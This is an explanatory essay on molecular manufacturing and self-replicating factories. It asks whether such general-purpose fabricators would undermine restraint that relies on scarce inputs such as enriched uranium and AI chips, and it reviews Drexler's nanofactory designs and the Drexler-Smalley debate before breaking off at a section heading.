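# Molecular manufacturing, self-replicating factories and control through scarce materials

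## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), often called molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way of using molecular-scale machines to make useful products with every atom in a specified place. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out its technical form in *Nanosystems* (1992). The self-replicating factory is a separate proposal that needs no molecular machinery. It is a set of machines that together can make every machine in the set without outside labour. Nobody has built either. Both would be general-purpose fabricators, meaning machines or sets of machines that turn a few simple inputs into a very wide range of products. This matters for security policy because governments now restrain some dangerous projects by controlling things that are hard to get.

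### How a scarce input can stop a project

Restraint here means keeping states, firms and groups from carrying out a dangerous or irreversible project. One way to do this is to withhold an input the project needs. If only a few suppliers control that input, they can stop the project by refusing to sell. Such an input is a chokepoint. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. The largest AI systems need leading-edge chips, and for some steps in making those chips there is only one company in the world, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

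The suppliers, or the few governments with jurisdiction over them, have to agree among themselves. They don't need a world government or the consent of the actor they refuse to supply.

Scarcity also makes a project easier to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the most dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. They think inspectors could verify the halt because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier projects need thousands of them, and few plants produce them. But chokepoints can weaken even without a fabricator. Scher and colleagues warn that supply bottlenecks may loosen if the world waits. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is already more doubtful, arguing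 that the logic of the technological chokepoint applies less and less cleanly as AI changes.

Bostrom imagines a world in which the bomb never had a chokepoint, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to ban glass and seize batteries, but fragments of glass would remain for a long time and people would hide what they had. Bostrom concludes that restricting materials is a great way to reduce some threats but useless against those whose ingredients are already everywhere or have too many other uses. Those threats would require policing thorough enough to catch anyone who starts preparing, and much stronger global governance. Because these known substitutes for chokepoints are so intrusive, it matters a good deal whether chokepoints last.

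Some hopes for the future require restraint that lasts far longer than any export control has so far. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe from extinction, delays irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord does not intend a literal freeze on progress, but even a loose version needs some way to stop any capable actor from going ahead alone.

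### The claim at full strength

If a small actor (a group with far fewer resources than a major state or a leading company) had a general-purpose fabricator, it could make any input it wanted from common feedstock, the raw material that goes into the machine, such as acetylene or natural gas. No supplier could stop it by refusing to sell, so every material chokepoint would disappear, along with any restraint that depended on them.

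Several writers come close to making this claim, mostly while discussing something else. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likens the technology to "perfect 3D printers that can produce anything". It adds that people might make everything in one location from extremely cheap inputs, and that widespread access could let people produce, on their own initiative, things as destructive as nuclear weapons. The British science historian James Burke gave a more optimistic version in 2013. According to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that grew out of Drexler's vision, Burke imagined a household machine that makes whatever its owner wants from dirt, air, water and a little acetylene. The machine would also copy itself, so that everyone would have one by 2042, and Burke thought governments would then have no purpose. Evans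 (2013), in *Forty years until we get "personal nanofactories"?*, points out that Burke overlooked how easily people could make weapons.

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, had already forecast that local production from local materials would progressively replace international trade, in raw materials as well as finished goods. Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that countries that need nothing from one another have less reason to stay on good terms. This worry is wider than the loss of chokepoints, because a country that trades has something to lose even when nobody is withholding a critical input from it. Self-sufficiency would remove that leverage too.

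More careful versions of the claim are narrower. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, expected in its 2015 review *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that APM would let people produce new weapons quickly and cheaply with an extremely small manufacturing base. Its guesses at the most worrying products included centrifuges for enriching uranium. But Drexler told the foundation that APM does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. He does suggest that APM systems could make everything modern industry makes, and more.

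That concession weakens the claim less than it might seem to. An actor trying to get around a chokepoint needs a machine that can make whatever the suppliers are withholding, not every conceivable thing. If the withheld item is a manufactured product, modern industry already makes it.

### What a fabricator can do with atoms

Scarce elements are a different case, because molecular machines could not turn one element into another. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Molecular machines would make and break chemical bonds, which involve only the electrons around the nucleus. Ordinary machines cut, melt, mix and join material in bulk, which doesn't change the nucleus either. A fabricator whose only raw material is acetylene, a gas of carbon and hydrogen, could in principle make diamond, but not silicon or uranium.

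The claim therefore applies differently to chips and uranium. Leading-edge chips are scarce mainly because few firms know how to make them, and their main ingredient, silicon, is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is hard. A fabricator might help with that by making centrifuges, but its owner would still have to find uranium.

### Two routes

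The molecular route leads to a nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough for a desk, in which fixed molecular production lines build large products. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, Drexler compares this to digital electronics. A computer uses billions of tiny electronic devices to organise bits, and a desktop factory would use trillions of tiny mechanical devices to organise atoms and molecules. The other route starts with machine tools, robots, smelters and chip plants much like today's and removes the human workers. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats the two routes as stages, with fully autonomous robot factories first and nanotechnology second.

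The molecular and factory routes are uncertain for different reasons. The serious doubts about the molecular route are whether the machine can work and whether anyone can build it. If it works as Drexler describes, it will also be small and use cheap feedstock. The physics of the factory route is not in doubt, because world industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, with human labour. But world industry is enormous and uses most of the periodic table, and nobody has shown that it can be shrunk to something a small actor could own, hide and supply.

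*Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, by the economist Robin Hanson, separates ideas that writers often run together. Hanson starts by assuming only that people can put some atoms where they want them, then adds four more assumptions one at a time: general-purpose plants displace specialised ones; small plants in or near homes take over most manufacturing; those plants become so cheap that they mostly stand idle; and a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Each added assumption could be wrong. General-purpose plants, for instance, displace specialised ones only if the savings from mass-producing them and retooling them faster outweigh the extra time, energy and material they use for the same job. Atomic precision alone gives better sensors and computers, but every supplier can still block production by refusing to supply.

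### The links

The same treatment works for the claim about chokepoints. At full strength it needs eight things to be true.

1. The machine is physically possible. This is a matter of physics and chemistry. Living cells settle part of it, since they contain molecular machines that build proteins to a genetic template, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes. They do not settle whether a machine could print almost any stable structure, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, allow that APM may not be feasible at all. 80,000 Hours reports a guess by the researcher Ben Snodin that advanced nanotechnology has a 20–70% chance of being possible in principle, which is a wide enough range to show how little anyone knows.

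2. Somebody can develop it. This is engineering, and money. *Nanotechnology and International Security* put a serious effort in the billions of dollars and thought it foolish to expect success from a small team in the near term. A small actor would then have to buy, copy or steal a machine that someone else had paid for. Snodin's guess for arrival by 2040, made in 2022 and by Snodin's own account unstable, was 4–5%. 80,000 Hours notes that automating research could shorten the wait significantly.

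3. The machine is general. Physics limits which structures any process can reach, and engineering decides how many of those one machine can manage. Generality comes in degrees. Hanson remarks that a "general" plant might make most consumer goods, or only most kinds of mattresses. For the claim to hold, the range has to include the particular things that suppliers withhold.

4. It achieves closure. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system can supply for itself, and reaching a high share is an engineering problem. A fabricator that needs even one imported part that few firms can make has brought a new chokepoint with it. With full closure the numbers grow quickly. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Treder, estimates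 that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Thirty doublings do give about 1.07 billion, provided that the feedstock keeps coming.

5. It runs on common elements. Physics rules here, for the reason given above: whatever elements the product contains, the feedstock must contain too. Even the enthusiasts leave themselves some room. In the account of Burke's machine that appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nanofabrication* (2018), the owner pours in water, air, dirt and "a few powders of rare elements if required". Every one of those powders has a supplier.

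6. Its energy use and size suit a small actor. Physics sets a minimum and engineering determines how far above it a real machine sits. A large plant with a heavy power supply is hard to pay for and hard to hide. Bostrom makes the corresponding point about uranium: any method of enrichment that takes less energy or a smaller industrial site wears down a barrier to the bomb, even though the amount of uranium in a bomb stays the same.

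7. The actor has the designs. A fabricator with no design file for a chip makes no chips. Producing the file is engineering, while secrecy, licensing and theft are matters of politics. SIPRI (2018), the Stockholm peace research institute, has raised a milder form of this worry about ordinary 3D printing, because people can send build files by email in ways that authorities struggle to detect or prevent. That helps an actor only where somebody has already written a file that works.

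8. Enforcers cannot react in time. This is politics, though engineering sets the clock. What counts is breakout time, the time between an actor's decision to evade a restriction and its having enough of the restricted thing to matter. Treder expected that governments would find nuclear programmes easier to track than nanotechnology arms programmes, and that a country with an approved design could produce huge numbers of weapons overnight. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capability, unless a government ran a secret crash programme. The two views are compatible. The specialists were talking about the years before a working machine exists, Treder about the nights after.

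The eight conditions are not independent, so multiplying separate guesses at their probabilities would be misleading. AI that automates research would both speed up development and supply designs. If closure is achieved, the machine is also more likely to be general, since a fabricator has to be fairly versatile to make all of its own parts.

Part of the claim can still hold if one of these conditions fails. If the smallest workable self-replicating factory covers several square kilometres, a small group could not own one unnoticed, but a middle-sized state could, and chip controls aimed at that state would stop working. If the machine is compact but needs a little of some rare metal, the chokepoint moves from the chip to the metal, and how much control remains depends on who mines the metal and how much each machine uses.

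The number of actors who have to get past enforcement also matters. Bostrom compares two cases in which a semi-skilled team of five needs a year of work. If the team makes one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it makes a germ that can kill billions from a single release, one successful team is enough. An irreversible project during a long reflection could resemble the germ. Restraint could then fail if the other seven links held fully and enforcers were too slow, the eighth link, just once.

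## How is a molecular factory supposed to work?

Most histories of molecular manufacturing start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in December 1959 about making things very small. *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960) describes a top-down approach. An operator would use remote-controlled mechanical hands to build hands a quarter of the size, then use those to build hands a sixteenth of the size, and so on. Each set would make ten smaller sets. Feynman reckoned that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. Near the end of the talk, he made the bolder suggestion that physicists might eventually put individual atoms wherever a chemist asked, provided that the arrangement was chemically stable.

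In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) started with the molecular machines in cells, which include motors, pumps and bearings made of protein. The ribosome, which builds proteins, assembles itself from more than 50 different proteins. Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that engineers didn't need to, because a protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences and a designer can use only those that fold predictably. Protein machines would need water and moderate temperatures, so their main use would be to build a second generation of machines from compact, strongly bonded solids. Drexler argued by analogy with biology and ordinary engineering, and gave no design for a factory.

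Five years later, in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called such second-generation machines assemblers. Open Philanthropy understood the assemblers in that book to be very small and mobile. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two designers of such systems, compares the assembler to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and controls where and when they react.

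*Nanosystems* (1992) moved the work into a factory. In the design that Freitas and Merkle describe, each device does a specialised job on a passing workpiece. No device can copy itself, but the full set can make another full set. The book keeps a stand-alone assembler of about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms as a possible intermediate step. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013), which summarises the technical case in *Radical Abundance*, gives free-moving machines no role and likens the system to a programmable "factory on a chip".

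Fixed stations in a factory are easier to engineer than free assemblers. A free assembler has to carry its own controls and a full set of tools, while a fixed station can repeat one reaction and draw power, instructions and coolant from the factory around it. Anyone who wants to regulate the machine would also be dealing with a more ordinary object, an appliance with pipes, a power supply and an owner.

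### From feedstock to product

A single molecular machine working at a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of material, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003). Nanofactory designs therefore use vast numbers of machines in parallel, and much of the design effort goes into supplying them and joining what they make.

The feedstock arrives as a solution of small organic molecules, and the factory has to pick out the right ones and orient them correctly. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposes doing this with receptors, pockets that each fit one kind of molecule, much as an enzyme's binding site does. A pocket picks up its molecule on the outside, carries it in and then changes to release it. Wrong molecules will sometimes get through, so the design sends the stream through a cascade of receptors, each removing more impurities.

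Next, the factory attaches the purified molecules to tools and makes them reactive. The tools then carry out mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules to a chosen place. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network that Freitas and Merkle lead, describes the cycle. A tool approaches the surface of the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, and withdraws so the factory can recharge it. Designers usually assume a very good vacuum, because tools this reactive would also react with stray molecules.

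Molecular machines are meant to make reactions more selective. In a flask, molecules collide at random, so a chemist who wants to change one bond among many similar ones may need a complicated strategy to protect the rest. A machine can target the bond by its location. It can also apply force, which supplies some of the energy that would otherwise come from heat. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration completed a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips that are, in theory, enough to build diamond and graphene and to make and recharge the tools.

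*Nanosystems* describes two kinds of machine for applying the tools. In a molecular mill, belts and rollers bring tools and workpieces together, and each meeting point performs the same reaction every time. A mill is fast and wastes little energy, but it can make only the part it was designed to make. A manipulator arm follows a program, so it can make many different parts, but more slowly. Drexler's factory uses mills to make various blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, then passes them to arms.

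Phoenix chose not to use mills, in which each station does only one operation, because a factory would need a great many different stations to reach closure, meaning the ability to make all of its own parts. As of 2003, nobody had worked out how many. Phoenix's factory instead uses small programmable fabricators, each of which makes a block about its own size, 200 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

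Both designs then use convergent assembly, joining small blocks into larger ones in stages, with bigger machines at each stage. Drexler's version has ten stages. Freitas and Merkle quote an illustration in which robots assemble a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assemble each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on; ten such levels would separate the car from molecules. Merkle proposed a simpler scheme in which eight cubes make one cube of twice the width, so going from a nanometre to a metre takes 30 doublings. Phoenix also joins blocks in eights. In a factory about a metre across, each cycle would take some hours and produce eight blocks of about 5 centimetres. Products could be folded up inside those blocks and later open out to be larger than the factory.

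With convergent assembly, no machine has to handle parts vastly smaller than itself. Once the pieces are large enough to see, assembling them resembles ordinary robotics, and Phoenix argues that present-day engineering could handle everything except the fabricator. The fabricator is a large exception, though, and Phoenix assumes that a working one already exists. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, is sceptical of the throughput calculations because nobody is close to building a convergent assembly system.

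### Why small machines can be fast

Suppose an arm of length L moves its tip at speed v. The time for one movement is proportional to L/v, so the number of movements per second is proportional to v/L. *Nanosystems* assumes that a smaller copy of a machine can move its parts at the same speed under the same mechanical stress. An arm 100 nanometres long would then work ten million times as fast as an arm one metre long.

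If arms handle parts in proportion to their own size, each movement shifts the same fraction of an arm's mass, whatever its size. The small arm therefore moves its own mass of parts in a ten-millionth of the time. Merkle's scheme for joining cubes depends on this. Freitas and Merkle suppose that the one-metre stage takes 100 seconds to assemble its product. The half-metre stage then takes 50 seconds, and a stage working on one-nanometre blocks takes about 100 nanoseconds. Four half-size machines feed each larger one. Each makes two blocks in the time the larger machine takes to assemble its product, so together they supply the eight blocks it needs.

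An arm that places single atoms needs a separate calculation. The one in *Nanosystems* contains about 4 million atoms. At a million operations per second and one atom per operation, it would handle its own mass in:

4,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 4 seconds

If its supports and drive machinery doubled the number of atoms, the time needed to place its own mass in atoms would be 8 seconds. A scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can move atoms with a sharp tip, would need about 10²⁵ seconds if it weighed 2 kilograms and placed ten carbon atoms a second. That is more than 20 million times the age of the universe. The microscope places atoms more slowly, but most of the difference comes from its much greater mass.

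In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler gave a rough justification for the figure of a million operations per second. Parts that move at 10 centimetres per second, spaced one nanometre apart, pass a given point 100 million times a second. Drexler cut this by a factor of 100 to allow for the rest of the system, and still concluded that a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. Rintamaki finds this rate reasonable, since the probes of some force microscopes already vibrate at hundreds of megahertz. The comparison is generous because a vibrating probe isn't picking anything up. A commenter on the review also notes that such speeds apply to up-and-down motion and that sideways motion is much slower.

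### How accurately an arm can aim

Heat makes every object jiggle, and an arm that jiggles too much will put its atom in the wrong place. The stiffer the arm, the smaller the movement. For a springy structure at ordinary temperatures, the average of the squared displacement in any one direction is

⟨x²⟩ = kT / S

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and S is the stiffness, the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. The formula follows from a standard result of statistical physics: the average energy stored in the spring, ½S⟨x²⟩, equals ½kT.

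According to Rintamaki, *Nanosystems* uses 10¹² newtons per square metre as the elastic modulus of diamond. At that value, a solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 nanometres thick, held at one end, has a sideways stiffness of about 24 newtons per metre at its tip. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so ⟨x²⟩ is about 1.8 × 10⁻²² square metres. The typical error in the tip's position is the square root of this, 0.013 nanometres, or about a twelfth of the 0.154 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

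This is why Drexler's arms are short and thick. A rod of the same thickness but twice as long would be one-eighth as stiff, and its typical error would rise to about a quarter of a bond length. Joints, gears and a hollow core would all make a real arm less stiff than a solid rod. Biological materials are softer still. In the 2015 conversation, Drexler described an early machine made of biomolecules that could position things to about a nanometre, which is too coarse for placing small molecules.

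Because a factory performs so many operations, rare large errors matter more than typical ones. Drexler wants the energy barrier against an unwanted result to exceed about 50 kT. If the arm's stiffness were the only protection, the nearest wrong site would have to be at least ten times the typical error away. For the diamond rod, that distance is 0.13 nanometres, slightly less than one bond length. This leaves a thin margin, and the reactions themselves would also have to be selective.

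Drexler's published error rates vary with the design. Freitas and Merkle give one error in 10⁸ operations as the tolerable rate for the minimal assembler and one in 10¹⁵ as the expected rate for mature systems. At one atom per operation, the higher rate would leave a flaw in nearly one in five copies of the 20-million-atom assembler, and the lower rate would leave some 50 billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram of diamond. These errors need not ruin the product, but the design has to tolerate them, as Drexler accepted in 1981.

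### Heat, power and feedstock

The designers have published figures for most of what an owner would have to supply.

| Quantity | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Drexler's 1992 factory | About 1 kg per hour, from a machine of about 1 kg | Freitas and Merkle |
| Waste heat at that rate | About 1.1 kW | Rintamaki |
| Time to make parts for a second metre-scale factory | About 1,000 seconds | Open Philanthropy |
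| Energy used by various processes | About 10⁵ to 10⁸ joules per kg | Freitas and Merkle |
| Main feedstock | Natural gas, propane or acetylene | Nanofactory Collaboration |
| Price of feedstock | About $0.10 to $0.50 per kg | Freitas and Merkle |

The one-kilogram factory would give off 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and would need a cooling system to remove it. *Nanosystems* describes a coolant in which tiny packaged particles of ice travel through branching channels in liquid pentane and melt as they absorb heat. According to Rintamaki, a cubic metre of the mixture absorbs 1.2 × 10⁸ joules, so about 9 millilitres a second would cool the factory. The same system is supposed to remove 100 kilowatts from a single cubic centimetre of machinery, which would require nearly a litre of coolant to flow through that cubic centimetre every second.

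Cooling probably limits how fast a molecular factory can run. Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes a passage in which Drexler puts the power density of tiny electric motors above 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre and adds that a cubic metre of them presumably could not run steadily. Drexler's cooling figure works out to 10¹¹ watts per cubic metre, ten thousand times less.

It is less clear what power supply the factory needs, because in Drexler's scheme it releases more energy than it uses. It takes in hydrogen-rich molecules and oxygen, keeps the carbon and in effect burns the hydrogen. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, an earlier book by Freitas, puts the gross release at 17 megajoules per kilogram of product. After losses, including 3 megajoules to drive the machinery, 12 megajoules remain, or 3.3 kilowatts at a kilogram an hour. However, joining the blocks afterwards uses energy, and the Nanofactory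 Collaboration lists electrical power among a nanofactory's requirements.

Less efficient machines would use far more. For one proposed assembler, Freitas and Merkle assume that making each bond wastes as much energy as the bond contains, or roughly 56 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Over the full range in the table, a factory producing a kilogram an hour would draw between 28 watts and 28 kilowatts. The top figure would overload the wiring of many houses but not that of a small workshop, so energy use alone would hardly stop a small actor from running the machine. Making a tonne a day at the same efficiency would take more than a megawatt, which is easier to notice.

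Feedstock would be an even weaker point of control. A kilogram of diamond takes about 1.1 kilograms of acetylene or 1.2 kilograms of propane, both sold in bulk. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a chemical processor could extract the necessary elements from local materials and the air, but would use more energy.

### What the first factories would make

The designs cover a much smaller range of products than "almost anything." According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the first commercial nanofactory would mainly make diamondoid products. These consist of diamond or similarly stiff solids with dense networks of strong bonds, such as silicon carbide and sapphire. Most of the machinery inside them would use only 12 elements, with carbon the most important. Making softer materials, including common organic substances, might require later factories with a different architecture.

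In the 2015 conversation, Drexler expects mature systems to work with more materials, including metals and semiconductors. A large nanofactory would be general-purpose because it contained many specialised production lines. Each added material would then need its own sorting equipment, tools and tested reactions, so the factory's range would grow one line at a time. A factory that could copy itself in diamond might still be unable to make many of the things its owner wanted.

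A factory limited to what *Nanosystems* analyses could not copy a leading-edge AI chip, for example, and would have to offer a substitute. The book leaves out nanometre-scale electronic devices, because their quantum effects make them hard to model, and describes computers that calculate by sliding tiny rods. It claims 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt for these computers, but Rintamaki could not find the calculation in the book and reports that later studies found more sources of friction than Drexler had counted. Drexler also expects that atomically precise electronics could use far fewer chemical elements than today's chips, but these electronics would be a different product and need their own design.

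Some of the numbers behind these designs come from measurement, such as the stiffness of diamond, the heat that hydrocarbons release when they burn, and the price of propane. All the figures for the factory's performance, including its output, speed, waste heat, error rate and copying time, come from calculation alone. According to Open Philanthropy, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review requested by the US Congress, named no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But the review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies such systems would reach.

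Drexler chose stiff, diamond-like parts partly because computers can model them well. Such parts bend little and have few ways to rearrange, so small errors in the model matter little. He concedes that they will also be among the hardest to make. The calculations are therefore more trustworthy for stiff machines, which nobody knows how to build, than for the softer machines that would have to come first.

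Rintamaki thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but he sees two weaknesses even in the stiff designs. Friction between moving parts at this scale is still poorly understood, and if losses in motors and gearboxes compound, a factory could take much longer than an hour to copy itself. Drexler also assumes that a damaged part fails immediately and visibly, but in a large system damage might build up slowly and go unnoticed. Either problem could make a nanofactory slower and less reliable without making it impossible. A failure at the tool tip would be more serious because every later stage depends on the reaction there, and Richard Smalley directed his attack on the whole idea at that reaction.

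## Did Smalley show that molecular assemblers are impossible?

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of buckminsterfullerene, a hollow molecule of 60 carbon atoms. He was a leading scientific advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. In 2001 he declared that the tiny robots Drexler had imagined would never exist. If he was right, molecular assemblers cannot provide a general-purpose fabricator, and only self-replicating factories made of ordinary machines could threaten control through scarce materials.

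Smalley had wanted much the same products as Drexler. In a 1996 talk quoted in Foresight Institute's *Why did Smalley change his mind?*, he looked forward to building objects with atomic perfection "on the dry side, without water and living cells". The next year he gave the keynote at a Foresight conference, and Pescovitz asked him what stood in the way of a universal assembler (*Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*). Smalley answered that adding one atom disturbs 10 or 20 others nearby. Each can move in three directions, so a machine might have to control 60 motions. He said a robot's finger could not do that by itself, but added that if the fingertip held a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up and steers a particular reaction), "then I think you can do it".

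### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley took a harder line in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied the central passages to a mailing list. Smalley's argument about fat fingers has five steps:

1. Whether a bond forms depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby.
2. To control a reaction, a machine must therefore control each of those atoms. An ordinary reaction involves 5 to 15 of them.
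3. Each atom needs its own manipulator.
4. Manipulators consist of atoms too, and the whole reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across.
5. There is no room for all the manipulators.

Steps 1 and 4 are sound. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains only about 176 atoms, so 15 mechanical tips could not fit in that space. Steps 2 and 3 are weak because Smalley assumes that controlling a reaction requires holding every atom involved.

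Smalley's sticky fingers argument is that the manipulator's atoms will bond to the atom it carries, so the manipulator will often be unable to release that atom in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and said that neither could be avoided.

Drexler and seven colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, published a rebuttal the same year. They objected that Smalley's robot placed up to a billion atoms a second, a thousand times the rate in *Nanosystems*, and that a diamond-like machine working at that speed would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. They took the mistake as a sign that Smalley had not understood the proposal. They may be right, but his finger arguments do not depend on speed.

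Their answer to the fat fingers objection was better. As Freitas and Merkle restated it in 2004, many reactions involve only two reactants. A surface can hold one while a single tip brings up the other, and the physicists Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If even one tip proved too bulky to place very small molecules reliably, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and the machine could position those. The result could still be atomically precise, because that term describes the finished product and doesn't require the machine to grip individual atoms.

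Freitas and Merkle replied to the sticky fingers objection by saying that some reactions will fail in this way and others will not. Smalley's own wording supports them, because he wrote that release would "often be impossible", which implies that a designer can sometimes avoid the problem. The usual way is to choose a load that bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. In one reaction that Merkle and a colleague studied by quantum-chemical calculation in 1998, a tool pushes a reactive carbon atom into a bond on a diamond surface, twists by 90 degrees to break one of its own bonds to that atom, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon on the surface.

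### What the ribosome proves

The rebuttal's most effective argument used the example of the ribosome, which joins amino acids one at a time, in an order set by a genetic message, to make a protein with every atom in its specified place. It does this without fingers for individual atoms, and it releases what it makes. If fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems, ribosomes could not work either.

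Every living cell contains a counterexample to the claim that molecular assemblers are impossible. Its molecular machines follow a program and build precisely at ordinary temperatures, despite constant thermal motion.

The ribosome is much weaker evidence that a nanofactory would work. A ribosome repeats essentially one reaction, which links any of about 20 amino acids by the same kind of bond. It works in water, relies on random motion to deliver its materials, and makes a flexible chain that folds up afterwards. A machine that builds diamond would need a set of different reactions on a stiff, crowded surface, and its product would not fold into shape afterwards. Freitas and Merkle ask why proteins should be the only class of structure that positional assembly can make. That is a fair reply to the claim that molecular assemblers are impossible, but it gives no reason to expect success with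 any particular material.

### Drexler's open letters

In April 2003, Drexler wrote an open letter accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work. Drexler called the manipulators in the 2001 article "Smalley fingers" and said that no proposal contained them, because positioning reactive molecules does not require them. His plan had always been to guide chemical synthesis by moving whole molecules into place. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review.

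Smalley promised an answer within a few weeks. More than two months later, Drexler's *Toward closure* (2003) compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley told the US Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require magic fingers. In March 2003 he again described the ultimate nanotechnology as building one atom at a time. Drexler asked whether Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position.

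The three statements conflict only if "one atom at a time" means the same thing in each. In that letter, Drexler pointed out the ambiguity: his goal was to control where each atom ends up in the product, while Smalley had attacked the idea of grabbing many neighbouring atoms at once. Smalley could consistently want that control and reject that method, but he had not shown that a machine must grab atoms this way to control where they end up.

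### The argument about water

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, published the main exchange on 1 December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters: Drexler's from April, Smalley's response, Drexler's reply and Smalley's conclusion.

Smalley began by apologising for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had led him into nanotechnology. He welcomed Drexler's agreement that "Smalley fingers" could not work, then argued that moving whole molecules would take even more fingers, because each molecule has several atoms to control. Here he repeated steps 2 and 3 of his original argument without defending them.

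Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, and Smalley then accepted that a machine using such tools could do precise chemistry. But he raised a new objection, that enzymes work only in water and so cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. An assembler with enzyme-like tools therefore could not make most of the materials on which modern technology depends if it used water, and would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries" if it did not. Smalley asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

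Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as solvent and random motion do in a flask. A machine could hold two reactants in the best alignment while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second, and could keep them away from other molecules they might react with. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could imitate some effects of a solvent or a catalyst. The machine would not need fingers to hold each atom, because the atoms inside a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose something else to make.

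In the last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that reliable control would require something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid. Known enzymes need water, he said, and this would limit the products to little more than "the meat and bone of biology". Smalley also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him, which does not follow.

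Chemists had already disproved the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a response from Drexler's side, cites work by Zaks and Klibanov, who reported in 1984 that many enzymes function in organic solvents. A few can act on vapours, with no liquid present. In a follow-up letter of June 2004, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the claim about water.

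Still, an enzyme in a dry solvent does not make silicon or steel, and a living cell had to make the enzyme. Drexler had a more relevant example in chemical vapour deposition, an industrial process in which gases react on a hot surface, without enzymes or water, and leave behind a solid such as diamond or a semiconductor. But the surface and the reaction conditions determine where the atoms settle, rather than a program that selects a site for each one. A nanofactory would have to combine the programmed assembly of ribosomes with the orderly growth of strong, dry materials in vapour deposition, and neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to a machine that did both.

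### A very short list

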